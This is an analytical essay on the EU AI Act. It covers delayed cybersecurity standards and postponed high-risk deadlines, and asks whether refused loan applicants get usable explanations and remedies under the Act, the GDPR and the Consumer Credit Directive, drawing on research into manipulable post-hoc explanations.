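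Setting these levels is only partly a technical task, because the number of suitable applicants the software may overlook determines how much unfairness applicants have to accept. Standards committees are unelected, and companies that sell AI systems help write the standards. The European Ombudsman records that a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about the transparency of the standards process and the range of experts on the responsible committee. The European trade union confederation also attended the committee's meeting in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The Commission's review is another safeguard, but a weak one on this point, because the Commission has little to check the committee's choice against if the Act requires only an "appropriate" level.

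The legislature had a good reason to use open terms. Attackers adapt, and a fixed list of tests from 2021 would have been out of date before the Act applied. Recital 12 makes a similar case for flexibility in the definition of an AI system, and Article 8 ties the requirements for high-risk systems to the state of the art. Nolte and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they warn that standards can fall behind the technology. But the argument for flexibility justifies only words such as "appropriate", whose meaning can change as defences improve. Alternating between "lifecycle" and "lifetime" or leaving "model flaws" unexplained does not make the Act more flexible.

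### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed that date. In October 2025 they decided to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this approach could undermine consensus.

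The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it takes legal effect on 14 October. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its quality management, so it does little for Article 15.

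The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is more relevant. Its consultation was due in August 2025 but began only in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists 15 July as the closing date. The summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* suggests that the draft would close one of the gaps, because it covers organisational measures as well as technical ones. It also promises "objective criteria", but it repeats the Act's list of attacks, which still ends with "model flaws".

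In November 2025 the European Commission responded to the delays by proposing to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other guidance. According to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the rules would have applied to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, within six months of the Commission deciding that enough support existed, and to regulated products within a year.

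Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards, late guidance and the late establishment of national authorities, without citing unclear wording as a cause. The postponement therefore confirms how much providers depend on standards, but it does not show that the defects Nolte and colleagues identified caused the delay.

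The Omnibus left the text of Articles 15 and 55 unchanged but added a rule to Article 42 on products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products. If these products meet that law's essential requirements, they also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The rule does not cover robustness.

Article 55 already applies, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers of the largest models may use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, though following a code does not create a presumption that they comply.

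The delay will still affect high-risk systems after the new dates. If the recruitment company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it may keep selling the same version without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

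## Does the Act give people affected by AI decisions usable explanations and remedies?

If a bank refuses a loan on the basis of an AI system's output, the final Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation. However, the bank largely decides what the explanation contains, and the Act gives the applicant no way to have the refusal reversed. Finck addressed this problem in her two 2022 papers, when the Act was still a draft. The legislature later added rights to an explanation and to complain, which were missing from the Commission's proposal.

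### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative context, the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing, as when developers look for errors in their own model. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict. For example, an applicant refused a loan may want to prove discrimination, so the bank has a reason to offer an explanation that nobody can contest.

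The paper covers local post-hoc explanations, in which a separate program works out after the decision why the model reached its result for one person. Some of these programs estimate how much each item of data influenced the result ("your low income counted most"). Others produce a counterfactual, a change that would have led to a different result ("you would have received the loan with €10,000 more income"). Both kinds work for almost any model, and a bank can use them without disclosing its model.

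Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant whom its model would have approved with €300 more income a month, a smaller loan request, or a different postcode. The postcode matters most to an applicant who suspects ethnic discrimination, but the bank can leave it out and mention only the income without lying.

Bordt and colleagues argue that nothing about the model determines which of these is the real reason. A complicated model combines many items of data, and there is no unique mathematical way to divide the result among them. The bank therefore has to make choices, and it can make them in its own favour. It chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and, for some methods, the reference group with which the applicant is compared.

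### What the experiments found

The team trained standard models on five public datasets and explained them with widely used tools, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE. The results varied with each of the bank's choices:

- **Method:** Four methods gave different explanations of the same prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large role to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains highest.
- **Choice of counterfactual:** In a German dataset on credit risk, every person had more than 100 possible counterfactuals.
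- **Model:** The team compared two credit models of similar accuracy that had reached the same decision about a typical person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.
- **Reference group:** In an artificial example, a different reference group moved almost all the influence from one item of data to another.

In one experiment, explanations revealed little about a model's quality. On breast cancer data, the team trained one model properly and another on random diagnoses. The first was right in 96% of cases and the second in 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

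The team used small textbook datasets and did not observe a real bank manipulating anything. The experiments show that banks have room for choice, but not how often they exploit it. A regulator could reduce that room by prescribing one method with fixed settings. The bank would still choose the model, but choosing one for its explanations takes far more effort than choosing a method.

Later technical work mostly supports the finding. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions, including what a person should change to get a different result. Yadav and colleagues answer part of the objection in *ExpProof* (2025). They use cryptography to let a company prove that it ran an agreed explanation method on its actual model, without revealing the model. This prevents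 the company from inventing an explanation, but the explanation it gives would still be only one of many possible explanations.

### Testing the model directly

Bordt and colleagues suggest that outside examiners test the model itself. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner must be able to submit cases and see the results. An examiner with that access can also submit pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, or compare approval rates between groups, so the bank's own explanation adds nothing.

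They also told legislators that if the Act was to require strong explainability, providers of high-risk systems would have to use simpler models that people can interpret directly, rather than black-box models, which are too complex for people to follow. They expected the simpler models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in adversarial contexts, and they acknowledged that the requirement might hinder innovation.

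There is a strong case for using outside testing to detect discrimination, which shows up across many applicants, but a weaker one for using it to find errors in a single case. If the bank used the wrong income figure for one person, comparing groups will not reveal it. That applicant needs to know which data the bank used, and the answer does not depend on which explanation method the bank prefers.

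### Reasons for official decisions

Public authorities had to explain their decisions long before AI. The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights require EU authorities to give reasons. In *Elf Aquitaine* (2011), the Court of Justice held that the reasons must give people enough information to tell whether the decision may contain an error and to challenge it, and must allow a court to review whether the decision is lawful.

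In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck (2022) conclude that this duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI, but that it leaves several points unclear and that neither data protection law nor the draft Act filled the gaps. Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers designed the duty for human officials, and AI systems may fail in other ways. Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity* (2023), on a later project by Melanie Fink, describes reasoning duties as protection against the known flaws of human decision-makers.

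The EU's planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS, for example, will screen visa-exempt travellers partly with a profiling algorithm. An official who refuses someone after an alert can write that the traveller poses a security risk, but may be unable to explain what the alert was based on. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, find that the remedies look complete on paper but prove insufficient. Travellers outside the EU also have trouble getting information and specialised legal help. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, large EU databases of this kind that enter service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply.

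Generative AI could make the duty easier to satisfy on paper. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how one AI system could recommend a result based on similar past cases while another writes the reasons for it. An overworked official might then sign reasons that no person had considered.

A defender of the existing duty could reply that human officials also invent reasons after deciding, and that courts judge the stated reasons rather than the official's thoughts. This reply works when the reasons refer to facts that a court can check, but not when the decision depends on a risk score that the authority cannot explain.

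### What the final Act gives a refused applicant

Four provisions of the final Act are relevant to the loan:

| Provision | What it requires | Limit for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider gives the bank the information it needs to interpret the score | The applicant does not receive this information |
| Article 27 | The bank assesses risks to fundamental rights before first use and notifies the authority of the results | The bank needs no approval and does not have to show the applicant the assessment |
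| Article 85 | The authority takes complaints about breaches of the Act into account | The applicant has no right under the Act to a decision on the complaint |
| Article 86 | The bank explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The bank does not have to reconsider |

Bordt and colleagues asked legislators to clarify whether Article 13 imposed a duty to explain. They read the draft as requiring transparency about how a system works, which is less than an explanation in the computer-science sense. The final version adds that the instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" leave open whether a system must have this ability.

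Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, expect the assessment to become a box-ticking exercise, partly because the Act provides for an automated tool to simplify it. Still, a bank that uses AI for credit scoring must record which groups its system may harm and how people can complain, and an authority could later hold the bank to that record.

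A complaint under Article 85 must concern a breach of the Act, so an unfair refusal alone is not enough. The GDPR offers stronger protection, since people can go to court if a data protection authority fails to handle their complaint.

Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions. The bank might comply by writing that software scored the application, that an employee confirmed the result, and that income and existing debts were decisive. The article doesn't specify how the bank should identify the main elements of its decision, so it could use the methods that Finck and her co-authors criticised.

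For credit scoring, the postponement to December 2027 covers Articles 13 and 27. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether applicants can rely on it before then.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. For many consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 does. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, applicants can demand a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. They can also ask the lender to review the decision, a right the AI Act does not provide.

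### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Under the GDPR, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. Dirutigliano and Baldini contrast this phrase with the AI Act's explicit right to an explanation. The Court of Justice narrowed this difference in a ruling on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

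The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is a counterfactual, and a company with more than 100 to choose from, as in the German credit experiment, could comply by disclosing the one least likely to cause trouble.

Another part of the ruling offers more protection. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge with that information could ask whether the postcode mattered, even if the company's explanation mentioned only income.

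The GDPR right covers only decisions made entirely by automated means. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore cannot easily avoid the GDPR by having an employee approve each refusal. Article 86 is most useful where AI only assists and a person really decides, but it sets no deadline for the answer. Under the GDPR, organisations must respond within a month, or within three months in complex cases, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*.

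### Can product-safety law protect fundamental rights?

The weakness of these individual rights is part of a wider dispute about the Act's design. A test before sale can find a toy part that is dangerous for any child. But a credit-scoring system is supposed to reject some people, and whether a particular rejection violates someone's rights depends on the circumstances.

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection. They argue that the two traditions are built differently, and that a law which joins them without allowing for this may not work. They expect practical and theoretical problems that those who implement the Act, and those who write future EU laws, will have to address.

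Smuha and Yeung are more pessimistic. They object that providers decide which risks to fundamental rights are acceptable, although other people bear those risks, and that most providers of the listed systems assess their own compliance. They cite a study by Larson and Jordan, who found 9 to 20 times as many toy recalls in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, as in the United States, which requires independent testing. This is only indirect evidence about AI, since a discriminatory score is much harder to notice than a broken toy. The number of recalls also depends on how actively authorities look for unsafe toys.

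von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, presents the EU's approach as driven by rights. The best defence of the Act is that it adds to data protection, equality and consumer law without replacing them. Checks before sale also protect people who never complain, including applicants who don't know why the bank refused them. The required documents and logs can later serve as evidence. Under Article 77 as adopted in 2024, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documentation and, if it is insufficient, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. This comes close to the outside examination that Finck and her co-authors wanted.

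The defence is convincing about the Act's design, because product-safety law can provide for inspections while other laws give individuals rights. It is weaker on Article 77, which lets authorities request tests but helps applicants only if authorities use that power.

Finck does not seem to have taken a general position on this dispute. The two 2022 papers express scepticism about particular tools and the draft's safeguards, while in the ZEISS interview she endorsed the product-safety approach. These views are compatible, because someone who distrusts explanations given after a decision has good reason to want checks beforehand.

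### Who would do the testing?

Montag and Finck think that putting the Act into practice takes several disciplines, as the title of their 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* states. Zhong's *Implementation of the EU AI act calls for interdisciplinary governance* makes a separate case that focuses on prohibited practices.

Assessing the refused loan would take more than one discipline. A statistician can measure whether the model rejects more people from certain neighbourhoods, but a lawyer has to judge whether the difference is unlawful. A psychologist could test whether applicants understand the bank's explanation. Article 70 of the Act similarly requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with expertise that includes AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states must report regularly on their authorities' resources.

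Finck has apparently not published an assessment of whether particular authorities meet this standard. She comes closest in the 2022 paper with Bordt and colleagues, where they warned that outside examiners would need considerable staff and resources. They wrote that even with full access to the code and training data, checking a system built by a large team might be very difficult or impossible.
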